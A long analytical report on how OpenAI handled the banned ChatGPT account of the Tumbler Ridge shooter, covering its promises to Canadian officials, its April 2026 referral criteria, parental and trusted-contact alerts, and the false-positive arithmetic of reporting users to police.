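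A referral could easily have failed even with fairly good odds at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that the report had a 90% chance of reaching the RCMP, and that officers had a 90% chance of matching it to her, a 60% chance of acting on it and a 50% chance of keeping the guns away from her until February. The chance of all four is then about 24%. If the last two chances were 80% each, it would be about 52%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and they depend on one another, since a detailed report would have raised all of them. The calculation still shows how a referral could have been clearly worth making even if it would probably have failed.

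It also leaves out ways a police visit might have helped without removing any guns. Her mother might have changed the lock on the safe, or a doctor might have admitted her to hospital again. But earlier hospital stays had not solved her problems, and she could have learned from a visit to hide her thoughts better. She also had eight months to look for other weapons.

Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies violence prevention at the University of Ottawa, told Cheng and Jones that OpenAI's silence was "a missed opportunity". Other crime experts said the police may have missed chances too. OpenAI had evidence that the attacker was thinking about killing other people, which the police may have lacked. The company's defenders could still argue that a force which returned the guns despite everything it knew would have ignored one more warning. On balance, a referral in June 2025 would have given the police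 a real chance to prevent the attack, though the public evidence doesn't show that they would probably have succeeded.

A later referral might have been more likely to work. By November 2025 she was allegedly planning an attack, and by January she was asking about her old school, at about the time her relative says the guns were returned to the home. A warning then would have reached police much closer to the attack, and a 30-day order could still have covered the day it happened. But OpenAI would have had to link the second account to her, or she would have had to write something there that was alarming enough on its own.

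## February and March 2026: the ban becomes public and OpenAI makes promises to Canada

For ten days after the attack, the public did not know that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account, although the company dealt with Canadian officials on each of the first three days. On 10 February Rick Glumac, British Columbia's minister of state for artificial intelligence, met OpenAI's representatives to discuss regulation. On 11 February the company's representatives met Meghan Sali, principal secretary to then-premier Eby. According to CFJC Today's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented ‘horrific’ Tumbler Ridge*, the timing was a coincidence, as the company was already talking to the province about opening an office there.

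The provincial government told reporters that on 11 February OpenAI's representatives said nothing about the shooter's use of ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). On 12 February, the company asked the province for contact information for the RCMP.

The silence may be excusable, because the RCMP named the shooter on the day of that meeting and the people in the room may not have known that OpenAI had banned her. The request for contact information is more awkward, because it suggests that OpenAI, or at least the staff who dealt with the province, had no ready way to reach the police force that should have received a referral in June 2025.

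The public learned of the ban on 20 February, when The Wall Street Journal reported it. OpenAI confirmed the ban and said that it had "proactively reached out" to the RCMP since the shooting, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Staff Sergeant Kris Clark of the RCMP agreed that the company had made contact after the attack, but suggested that the newspaper's headline, about employees who "raised alarms" months earlier, was "somewhat misleading", the Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported. Someone reading the headline quickly could have thought that OpenAI's staff had warned the police, who had done nothing.

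Solomon, the federal AI minister, said the next day that he was "deeply disturbed" and summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa, according to Global News (2026). After the meeting on 24 February, he said the company's officials had brought no "substantial new safety measures" but would return with "concrete proposals", according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). The meeting did not cover the details of the shooting because the police were still investigating. On 25 February Solomon told reporters that "of course a failure" had occurred, according to Taylor's *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened new legislation if the company did not change quickly.

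### The letter of 26 February and the replies to it

O'Leary's letter arrived two days after the meeting. In it, she described the looser referral criteria and made several new commitments. The ministers had asked for at least one of these, since O'Leary wrote that the company would set up contacts with Canadian police at their request.

Eby called the commitments "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge", according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. He objected that OpenAI was still setting its own reporting threshold and would face no apparent consequences for failing to meet it. He wanted a national minimum standard instead. Taylor Owen of McGill University, who sat on the federal government's expert panel on online safety, similarly criticized ministers for using the threat of regulation to get companies to regulate themselves. He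 called this "the wrong approach" in Osman's *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (2026).

O'Leary argued briefly for keeping some threshold. She wrote that referrals involve "complex, challenging decisions" because OpenAI has to protect its users' privacy as well as public safety, and the vast majority of users behave responsibly. She did not estimate how many harmless people would be reported to the police under a lower threshold. Without that estimate, the ministers could not tell whether OpenAI had balanced privacy and safety well in June 2025, or whether it was doing so when she wrote.

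Michael Geist, a professor at the University of Ottawa, thought that lower, mandatory reporting standards could harm privacy. He compared chatbots to email, saying people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their messages and report on them. The technology commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison because chatbots are "designed to be agreeable and persuasive". BetaKit reported both views in *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

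Mac's point is a better argument for controlling a chatbot's answers than for reading users' messages. Geist's comparison also fits this case imperfectly, because OpenAI was already scanning conversations and its staff had already read Van Rootselaar's. The remaining privacy question was whether the police should see them too. For a harmless user, that could still lead to a police visit, which is a real harm but a smaller one than starting to monitor a service that nobody monitors now.

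### What OpenAI promised and what it delivered

**Referral criteria.** O'Leary promised to work with the Canadian government and experts on the criteria, to keep analysing how OpenAI assesses risk, and to provide "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". Officials could confirm whether the joint work took place. Anyone could check the promise of transparency if OpenAI published how many users it refers, in which countries, and how many of them turn out to be dangerous. The company published a description of its criteria in April, but its counts of government requests for the first half of 2026 leave out referrals. On 30 April Solomon was still complaining that "we don't understand what's in the black box of their enforcement threshold", according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*.

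OpenAI promised **a direct contact for Canadian police**, which would make referrals faster but not more common. In February, word of the two accounts took days to reach Canadian investigators through the FBI. The Next Web (2026) reported on 25 April that OpenAI had established the contact, but it cited O'Leary's letter, in which she said only that the company would do so. Five days later, Narcity still listed the contact among OpenAI's promises. Setting up a contact is not difficult, so OpenAI may well have done it by now, but neither report is good evidence that it has. The RCMP could easily confirm whether the contact exists.

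**Local crisis resources.** O'Leary said OpenAI would do more to direct users in distress to local help, such as a helpline in their country or region, when it knows where they are. She also promised an emphasis on de-escalation. The commitment to local help is the easiest for an outsider to test. A researcher in British Columbia could send ChatGPT distressed messages, record which services it recommends, and repeat the test from another province. Solomon asked for the same thing again in March, and at the end of April it was still on the list of promises. The commitment matters most for people who are a danger only to themselves, because OpenAI's policy in August 2025 was not to refer them to the police.

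O'Leary promised to strengthen OpenAI's system for detecting returning users, which Van Rootselaar had evaded, and to give priority to finding "the highest risk offenders". Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that by September OpenAI was saying it had improved this detection.

OpenAI can't directly measure how often its system misses banned users who return, because it can count only the ones it catches. This makes it hard to know how much the system has improved. Outside researchers could get themselves banned and try to come back, but that would test only the tricks they thought of, and it would break OpenAI's rules.

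OpenAI could say, without any new research, whether its software ever flagged the second account. Mark Follman, the Mother Jones editor who reported on the chats, told Vennavally-Rao that he had asked the company this and that it had declined to answer any of his questions. If the software did flag the account, reviewers had another chance to stop her, and better detection of returning users would fix only part of the problem. If it didn't, the classifiers may have missed her too.

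**Review of automated thresholds.** O'Leary committed OpenAI to "periodically assessing" its automated thresholds for violence. A classifier typically gives each message a score, and a person reviews the message only if the score reaches the threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous users but also gives reviewers more harmless conversations to read. O'Leary didn't say how often OpenAI would assess the thresholds, or promise to publish the results or lower any threshold. OpenAI could therefore keep this commitment without changing anything, and nobody outside the company can check whether it has done so without access to its records.

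It also addresses a step that worked in June 2025, when the software flagged the account. Marc Miller, the minister of identity and culture, made this point in April when he called the mistake "fundamentally a human error", Narcity reported. The cut-offs would matter more if the software missed the second account.

### Altman's talks with Solomon and Eby

On 27 February Solomon said he would meet Altman the following week, and would also meet other AI companies to get a "consistent and clear approach to escalation" (Osman, 2026, *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols*). BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reported that federal officials had not yet talked to Google, Meta or Anthropic about when they report users. A stricter rule at OpenAI alone would do little about a dangerous user who moved to another chatbot.

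Solomon and Altman spoke by video on 4 March. Ernst quoted Solomon's statement after the call at length in *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. The statement repeated much of O'Leary's letter but included a few new items.

| Subject | O'Leary's letter, 26 February | Solomon's account of the call, 4 March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police contact | Direct contacts with Canadian police | A direct contact with the RCMP |
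| People in distress | Local helplines and other support | Local support services |
| Experts | Work with the government and experts on the referral criteria | Consider how to include Canadian privacy, mental-health and police experts in reviewing high-risk cases |
| Returning users | Stronger detection | A full report on the new detection systems |
| Automated thresholds | Periodic assessment | Not mentioned |
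| Previously flagged cases | Not mentioned | Review them under the new criteria and report missed cases to the RCMP |

The promise on experts is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI agreed only to assess how it might include them. The promise to report on detection systems is firmer, because OpenAI must hand over a report to keep it. At the end of April, Solomon was still describing the report as something the company had promised.

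Eby also met Altman in March. According to *Altman to apologize to Tumbler Ridge as Canada presses OpenAI*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News, Altman agreed to apologise publicly, in coordination with the mayor of Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI agreed to help the province write recommendations for a federal reporting standard. OpenAI delivered the apology in April. Eby had just said that companies could not be trusted to set their own thresholds, yet he was now asking one of them to help draft the threshold for all of them. But OpenAI knows more than any government about what its reviewers see, so excluding it would also have had drawbacks.

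### The review of old cases

The most important new item from the March call was Solomon's request that OpenAI review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to report it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon said Altman had told him this work was already underway.

OpenAI would not comment to Osman on the request. Its spokesperson did not specifically confirm the review to BetaKit, but spoke more generally about stronger referral criteria. The public evidence that the review began is therefore Solomon's account of a private conversation. Altman probably said something of the kind, since Solomon had no obvious reason to invent it and OpenAI didn't deny it, but that doesn't establish how thorough the review was.

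Solomon gave two public updates on OpenAI in April, but reports of them don't include how many cases the company reopened or passed to the police. If OpenAI reopened a thousand Canadian cases and reported three to the police, the new criteria would hardly differ from the old ones in practice. If it reported three hundred, either the old criteria missed many worrying people or the new ones flag many harmless ones, and the police could find out which.

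Old cases are also harder to judge than new ones. Suppose OpenAI banned a user in April 2025 for writing about attacking a workplace. A reviewer in March 2026 could ask whether the case would have met the new criteria at the time, which is the test Solomon described, or whether the person is dangerous today. But an eleven-month-old conversation would be weak grounds for relying on the American emergency exception. The reviewer would also not know what the user had done since the ban, unless OpenAI had found another account. The police could find out, which is an argument for reporting the more serious old cases even when the danger may have passed.

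The request raises the question of when OpenAI loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun working on them with experts "several months ago", and Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer. If the looser criteria were in force before the attack on 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to its old cases, including Van Rootselaar's. Companies don't usually reopen every old decision when they change a rule, but OpenAI had banned only a small fraction of its users for violence, and its staff had argued over her case.

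### Who could check the promises

Solomon assigned the checking to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studies the risks of advanced AI. On 10 April he said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). On 30 April he told reporters that the process wasn't finished and that the institute was still working out what it would get from OpenAI, including sensitive information about algorithms. He said it was "probably a little beyond negotiating the info".

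The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the later one is more believable because it was less convenient for Solomon to make. It also means the government was still deciding what its experts would be able to see nearly two months after the call. At the same time, Solomon was saying that the government had to see OpenAI's information before it could regulate, so delays in providing it could also delay any new law.

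In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its "policies, practices, and the specific interactions" between its products and the shooter. The commissioner's office said OpenAI did not comply, so the office tried to compel disclosure, opening an investigation in June and issuing an order in September. By 30 October, OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

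OpenAI did not immediately respond to the news agency's request for comment. It may have reasonable legal grounds for withholding the material, since it had no Canadian office when the commissioner first asked and the order covers a dead user's private conversations as well as company policies. Keeping the conversations private would be fairly easy to reconcile with O'Leary's concern for privacy, but withholding the policies would be much harder to reconcile with her promise of transparency. The policies contain no users' private information, and an outsider would need them to check most of what she promised.

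## April 2026: the apology and the published rules for reporting users

Altman's apology to Tumbler Ridge is dated 23 April 2026, 72 days after the attack, and became public the next day. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not told the police about the account it closed in June 2025. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Turki's *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026). Darryl Krakowka, the mayor of Tumbler Ridge, asked for "care and consideration" while people grieved.

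The Next Web pointed out that Altman's letter announced no specific policy change and did not mention the employees who had wanted to call the police. Altman apologised that OpenAI had not called them, but did not say whether the rule had been wrong or the company's leaders had misapplied it. OpenAI described the rule five days later, on 28 April, in *Our commitment to community safety*.

### From a flagged message to a police report

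The software that starts the process analyses users' behaviour as well as their words. The tools OpenAI listed detect different things. Hash-matching can detect a copy of a known attacker's video but not a newly written sentence. Blocklists catch particular terms, while a classifier can score a message that contains none of them. A reasoning model might detect when questions about a film turn into questions about a real building. OpenAI did not say which tools it relies on for violence or how sensitive it makes them, so outsiders can't estimate how many worrying conversations no human reads.

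Warning signs that emerge gradually are especially hard to detect. OpenAI acknowledged that each message can look harmless while the pattern across several conversations is alarming, and it promised to explain more within weeks. Its follow-up post on context in sensitive conversations described safety summaries, which give ChatGPT background about possible risks. OpenAI reported that safe responses in cases involving harm to others had improved by 52% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. But this figure measures ChatGPT's answers, so it doesn't show whether the software now sends more of the right cases to reviewers.

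OpenAI said reviewers judge whether a user broke a rule "and/or" may carry out an act of violence, so a user who broke no rule can still worry a reviewer enough for the case to go further. This might happen to someone who asks only lawful questions about old massacres. Reviewers can also dismiss a case or "deprioritize" it as low risk. A deprioritized case presumably stays in a queue, but OpenAI didn't say whether anyone returns to it.

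Staff investigate cases with signs of "potentially serious, real-world harm" more deeply and assess the overall risk "using structured criteria". Such criteria are usually a fixed set of questions that every assessor has to answer, so that assessments depend less on hunches. About a dozen employees reportedly debated Van Rootselaar's account without agreeing, so a set of questions might have helped them, if they didn't already have one. OpenAI did not publish the criteria or explain what combination of answers leads to a referral.

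Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, but it is unclear whether they can insist on a referral or only advise, and OpenAI did not say who makes the final decision. The Next Web objected that leaders could overrule worried staff again, as they reportedly did in June 2025, and OpenAI described no safeguard against this.

OpenAI aims to revoke access as soon as it finds an offence that deserves a ban, but a deeper investigation takes longer. A user who is banned learns that the company has noticed the messages, possibly before the police know anything. Waiting is also risky, because ChatGPT might keep helping someone dangerous. In the few cases where a referral looks likely, OpenAI could call the police first and agree with them when to close the account. It did not say whether it does this.

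OpenAI also looks for a banned user's other accounts. In *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Harrison Dupré wrote that OpenAI's support staff had encouraged users to open new accounts after a deactivation. If they gave the same advice to people banned for violence, they may have helped those people return.

OpenAI also didn't explain what it sends to the police, but a case in Brazil gives some idea. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a farmer who had allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he planned to murder his young son and attack the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators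 couldn't tell from the referral whether ChatGPT had discouraged him, encouraged him or treated his messages as fiction.

OpenAI described a way for users to appeal a ban, but not a referral to police. A harmless user may therefore recover their account, but OpenAI can't take back what it told the police.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI can also alert people close to a user, although it designed these alerts mainly for self-harm. In August 2025, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Police who already knew about a suicidal user could still ask for data, because the emergency standard in OpenAI's December 2025 law enforcement policy covers danger to "a person", which includes the user (OpenAI, 2025).

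OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can change some settings but can't read the conversations. If software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent, sharing only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. OpenAI (2025) said in an October document on user safety that it might also share such information with emergency responders.

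OpenAI had suggested in August 2025 that adult users might be able to choose someone for ChatGPT to contact in severe cases. In April 2026 it said this feature was coming soon, and on 7 May it began the rollout. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how the feature works. A user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation. A small team then reviews the case. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message saying that self-harm came up, without a transcript.

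OpenAI tries to complete these reviews in under an hour. In April, it gave no such target for police referrals, although an hour could matter just as much when someone is about to attack a school.

As launched, Trusted Contact does not cover threats to other people. Users can also remove their contact at any time, which makes sense for voluntary support but would make the feature a poor way to stop someone planning a murder. Neither Trusted Contact nor parental controls could have alerted anyone in June 2025, because OpenAI had not launched either one. Van Rootselaar, who was 17, would also have been too young for Trusted Contact.

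In July 2026, OpenAI made a change more relevant to her case. It began telling parents with linked accounts when it bans their teenager for breaking its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). If OpenAI had done this a year earlier and the accounts had been linked, the shooter's mother would have learned of the ban while there was still time to change who could open the gun safe. A parent can act on much weaker evidence than the police need. But notifying a parent is a poor substitute for a referral to the police when the parent may also be in danger, and Van Rootselaar's mother was one of the first people she killed.

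Testers have raised doubts about whether the older alerts work. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the American non-profit Common Sense Media in October 2026, reported that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the findings. These results are worrying for families who rely on the distress alerts, but they have little bearing on the newer ban notices. OpenAI sends a ban notice after it has already decided on the ban, so the software doesn't have to detect anything further.

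### How the criteria changed, and when

OpenAI described its referral criteria in three documents over eight months.

| | Post of 26 August 2025 | Letter of 26 February 2026 | Statement of 28 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danger required | "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "imminent and credible risk" | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| Target, means and timing | Not mentioned | User may not discuss them | User may not explicitly discuss them |
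| Who assesses the case | A small team trained on the usage policies | Outside expertise added for difficult cases | Trained reviewers, then a deeper investigation, with experts on difficult cases |
| Result | OpenAI "may refer" the case | The risk merits a referral | "we notify law enforcement" |

The April rules changed the evidence needed to report a user more than the level of danger required. OpenAI's spokeswoman described the threshold applied in June 2025 as a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, which is close to the April wording. But reviewers may now find that risk even if a user hasn't spelled out whom they will attack, how and when. Reviewers will probably identify more real threats as a result, but also mistake more harmless users for dangerous ones.

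OpenAI's August post does not mention target, means or timing. O'Leary wrote that the criteria had become "more flexible" about their absence, which implies that reviewers had previously expected them. She did not say whether users had needed to state all three or whether a missing one had only counted against a referral.

The April wording could also cover a wider range of harm, because it no longer includes the words "serious physical". This may just be loose drafting, since OpenAI still reserves the deeper investigation for potentially serious harm. However, according to Rijo, OpenAI later linked to two news reports as examples of useful referrals, and one was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Stalking can lead to physical violence, so the example doesn't show whether OpenAI now reports other kinds of harm.

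OpenAI's rule for notifying the police probably requires an imminent and credible risk, because the April statement sets that standard where it says when OpenAI notifies them. The statement also refers to a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence", which seems to set a lower bar, since almost anyone who writes angrily about another person poses some potential risk. But OpenAI uses that phrase to explain why its criteria are flexible.

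OpenAI has given no exact date for the change. O'Leary said only that experts had begun helping "several months" before her letter. If that means three to six months, the experts started between late August and late November 2025. The looser criteria took effect after the June ban and no later than the day of the letter, so the change came before 28 April.

Much of the April statement was already public. OpenAI had disclosed in August 2025 that reviewers read some conversations and might report users to the police. That disclosure caused the opposite backlash. Al-Sibai, also writing for Futurism, reported that people were "incensed" that OpenAI might call the police on them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* covered the same process in October. O'Leary's letter had already included the flexible criteria and the experts.

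The April statement added detail about the steps between a flag and a referral, including the structured criteria and the separate investigation. It also replaced "may refer" with "notify" and set out the rules for ChatGPT users everywhere, whereas O'Leary had addressed her letter to one government and promised to adapt the protocol to Canada.

OpenAI kept revising its safeguards after April but appears not to have changed the referral criteria. On 30 October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seemed fixated on violence, and that the company might temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). It said it still relied on mental-health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. A new version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026),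 which took effect on 20 November, warns that users who break the rules may lose access or face "other penalties".

### Four cases under the old and new criteria

OpenAI has published no worked examples, so predicting what its staff would do is partly guesswork. The comparisons below assume that the old criteria required credible and imminent planning, and that reviewers expected a target, means and timing.

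Suppose a novelist spends three weeks using ChatGPT to write a book about a school shooting. Her draft names the school, the rifle and the date. A reviewer working through a checklist would find all three details, but the school is invented and the date is part of the plot, so there is no credible threat. She should not be referred to police under either version of the rules.

The new criteria still slightly increase her risk of a mistake, because reviewers can rely more on inference. If she stopped sending chapters and asked how a teenager in her own town could get a rifle, she might be doing research, but an attacker with a cover story might ask the same thing. The October changes affect her more directly. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct a past attack for any user, whatever the reason. The software might also mistake three weeks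 of violent chapters for a fixation and end her chats.

The new criteria could make a bigger difference when an angry user names a target. For example, a man might write that he is going to kill his supervisor, and give her name, without mentioning a weapon or a date. Under the old criteria, reviewers might have banned him but probably would not have called the police, because two of the three expected details were missing.

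Under the new criteria, his other conversations matter more. If he has calmed down by Monday and wants help finding another job, a referral would still be hard to justify. If he has written about her every night for two weeks and asked what time she leaves work, reviewers could reasonably find the threat credible and close enough to report. The police could also act on the report, since they would know whom to warn. The Brazilian farmer allegedly had specific targets too, including his son, though he might have met the old criteria if he discussed how and when he would attack them.

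The outcome is harder to predict for a user who is vague but fixated on past attacks. He might spend a month asking about the same few massacres and which attackers people remember, and write that he understands those attackers, but never mention doing anything himself. The old criteria would have given reviewers almost no basis for referring him to police. They might not even have banned him, because OpenAI allows factual and historical questions about violence.

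The new criteria are flexible enough to include a user who is fixated on old attacks, but reviewers would still need some reason to think that violence was imminent, because people can have such a fixation for years without hurting anyone. An expert might see a warning if the user changed the subject, for example from the attackers' childhoods to how long the police took to arrive.

Since the October changes, OpenAI has had a milder response available for him. Ending his chats might interrupt the fixation, though it could also make him angrier or send him to another chatbot. If he returns to the same account after a temporary pause, reviewers can still see what he wrote before, whereas if he is banned and opens a new account, they may not recognize him.

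The June 2025 account seems to fall between the angry user and the fixated one. The means of violence were presumably guns, but no public report of the June messages establishes a target or a date.

### Would OpenAI report the June 2025 account today?

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account "if it were discovered today". Besides the problem of hindsight, this is hard to reconcile with a rule that still requires imminence. The rule no longer requires a stated date, but OpenAI must still believe that an attack may come soon.

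The June messages may have contained signs that an attack was close. If so, OpenAI had a decent argument for a referral even in 2025, and its statement that it saw no credible and imminent planning looks weaker. Another possibility is that there were no such signs, and OpenAI now treats anyone who seems dangerous and could act at any time as an imminent risk. In that case, the threshold has fallen further in practice than the published wording suggests, and many more users might meet it.

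A more charitable explanation is that behavioural experts can recognise signs of an approaching attack that other reviewers miss. The same messages could then have fallen short of the threshold for referral in June 2025 and meet it now, even if the meaning of "imminent" hasn't changed. But the attack came eight months later. An expert who had predicted violence within days would have been wrong about the timing, although a referral based on that prediction could still have saved lives.

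OpenAI would probably report a similar account today, because any manager who considers overruling worried staff knows what happened at Tumbler Ridge after staff were overruled. That would make referrals more likely even if the criteria had not changed. But fear of another massacre may fade, and it can also push managers to report people who pose little danger.

A blind test would show more than O'Leary's assurance. OpenAI could remove anything that identifies Van Rootselaar from the June conversations and mix them with those of, say, 200 other users it banned for violence around the same time. Reviewers who didn't know which account was hers would then apply the April criteria to all of them. The criteria would be fairly selective if the reviewers referred her account and ten others, but if they referred 150 others, they would have caught her mainly by reporting most of the accounts.

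Even this test would be imperfect, because nobody would know for certain which of the other 200 people had been planning something. Some reviewers might also recognise her messages, especially if the court-ordered release makes them public. But OpenAI could hire assessors who had not followed the case, and it could use the old cases from the review Solomon requested in March as a comparison group.

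The assurance also covers only cases that OpenAI has discovered, and looser referral criteria can't help with conversations that never reach a reviewer. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's software flagged the second account before the shooting.

### Criticism of the April statement

Harrison Dupré objected that OpenAI's statement did not mention Tumbler Ridge or any other case of violence linked to ChatGPT. She thought a reader unfamiliar with the background would think the danger was theoretical. OpenAI published the statement while reporters were asking it about seven lawsuits from Tumbler Ridge families. The lawsuits became public the next day.

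OpenAI's statement doesn't discuss the Tumbler Ridge case, so readers can't tell which step failed in June 2025 or which of the listed safeguards OpenAI added in response. There were ordinary reasons to leave the case out of a general policy document, since the police were still investigating, lawsuits were coming, and Altman had apologised to the town only days earlier. But a short account that didn't quote the messages could have provided this information while revealing little that the company hadn't already disclosed.

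Harrison Dupré also complained about the lack of detail on how OpenAI assesses threats. The company has a reason to keep some of this secret, since a published list of warning signs would help dangerous users avoid them. But it could still disclose how many cases reach each stage, how long reviews take and who can block a referral, because these details wouldn't help anyone evade detection.

The April statement contained no figures of this kind, and OpenAI named no outside auditor to check whether staff followed the process. It partly addressed this in October, when it disclosed more than 200 referrals for the third quarter and promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first should appear in early 2027 and cover July to December 2026. It is supposed to include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but Rijo noted that OpenAI had not committed to any particular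 measure, such as referrals by country or the number of bans. The company will also decide which findings are "meaningful" enough to share.

Regular reports would make it easier to notice if OpenAI raised the threshold again, as long as it counted referrals the same way each time. They would not show whether it made the right decisions about the users it didn't report. To judge those decisions, someone outside the company would need to read a sample of the cases that reviewers dismissed, or that ended in a ban without a referral, as the June 2025 case did.

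## From May 2026: how many users to report, and what false alarms cost

In early May 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's staff had argued about violent users besides Van Rootselaar. According to Wells, in *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*, employees had objected when the company did not tell the police about people who described plans for real-world violence to ChatGPT. According to Inshorts' short summary of the newspaper's article, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, staff at one meeting pushed for more referrals than the 15 to 30 a year that OpenAI typically made, while its lawyers argued for protecting users' privacy.

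OpenAI was making 15 to 30 referrals a year, or one or two a month, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. If the rate was the same in June 2025, the employees who wanted to report Van Rootselaar were asking their leaders to do something the company rarely did, which makes the refusal less surprising. Such a low rate would also give the employees' alarm a little more weight, because they would have seen few referrals and known how bad a case usually had to be.

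The lawyers may have been worried about legal risk as well as users' feelings. Under American law, the company might have to defend its good-faith belief that there was an emergency each time it makes a referral. The legal department and the investigations team both report to Kwon, so he may have been in charge of both sides of the argument.

### How many users OpenAI reports

OpenAI's only official figure is newer and much higher, at more than 200 referrals from July to September 2026. At that pace, the company would make more than 800 a year, about 27 times the top of the older range.

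The two figures may not count the same thing. The older one is a number of cases, whereas OpenAI might count two referrals if it reports one user to two agencies. OpenAI may also have included kinds of harm that the newspaper's sources left out. But differences in counting would have to be very large to explain the whole increase. Even if three-quarters of the 200 referrals were of a kind the older figure excluded, OpenAI would still be making about 200 comparable ones a year, more than six times as many as before.

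The looser criteria and managers' fear of missing another attacker probably explain much of the rise. Growth in ChatGPT's users can't account for an increase this large. So the new rule seems to have changed what OpenAI does, which was hard to tell from the wording alone.

It is unclear whether the extra referrals are good ones. According to Rijo, OpenAI wrote that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but did not say how many led to arrests or charges, how many involved a threat to a particular person, or which countries' police received them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) added that outsiders cannot check the number of referrals.

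At least one of the two news stories OpenAI linked to as examples is about a referral it made before the third quarter began. On 13 August, Brazilian authorities released the farmer accused of planning to kill his son. They had held him for 54 days, so they must have detained him around 20 June. The story may still be a fair example of a useful referral, but it is not evidence about the 200.

OpenAI's Trust & transparency page leaves out referrals over violence, but it does count emergency requests from the police, which are useful for comparison. The police sent 10 in the second half of 2025, when OpenAI was making roughly 8 to 15 referrals every six months, if the newspaper's range applies to that period. They sent 28 in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI then made more than 200 referrals in three months. OpenAI now contacts the police about apparent emergencies far more often than they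 send it emergency requests.

According to the same page, OpenAI made 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse in six months, but the number of people involved is probably well below that. OpenAI explained in an earlier report on child safety that it may file several reports about one user or one image, and that the total includes supplements to previous reports. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit, whose staff review them before sending them to the police.

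Child-abuse images are also much easier to judge than threats. A reviewer can usually tell whether an image is illegal, and hash-matching can recognise known images, but nobody can tell from an angry message whether its writer will act on it. OpenAI can therefore report large numbers of users for child abuse without accusing many innocent people, but it can't assume the same about violence.

### Why a good detector still flags mostly harmless people

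A false positive is a harmless user whom OpenAI flags or reports as dangerous. The number of false positives depends on how accurate the software and reviewers are and on the base rate, the share of users who are planning violence. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate system flags far more harmless people than dangerous ones.

Suppose ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, which is about its real size, and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. The 1,000 is invented, as are all the rates that follow.

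Software that flagged 90% of the planners and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 other users would be impressive. It would find 900 planners, but it would also flag about 120,000 of the 1.2 billion harmless users. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be planners.

Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Strict reviewers might refer 80% of the planners they see and 1% of the harmless users, while looser reviewers might refer 95% and 5%.

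| | Strict reviewers | Looser reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planners reported | 720 | 855 |
| Harmless users reported | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 38% | 12% |
| Planners not reported | 280 | 145 |

The looser reviewers report 135 more planners and 4,800 more harmless users than the strict reviewers, or about 36 extra false reports for each extra planner. The strict reviewers also make many false reports, with five harmless users for every three planners, but the additional reports are much less accurate. The looser reviewers' overall ratio is about seven harmless users for each planner, so anyone who judged the change by that ratio would underestimate how many false reports it added for each extra planner.

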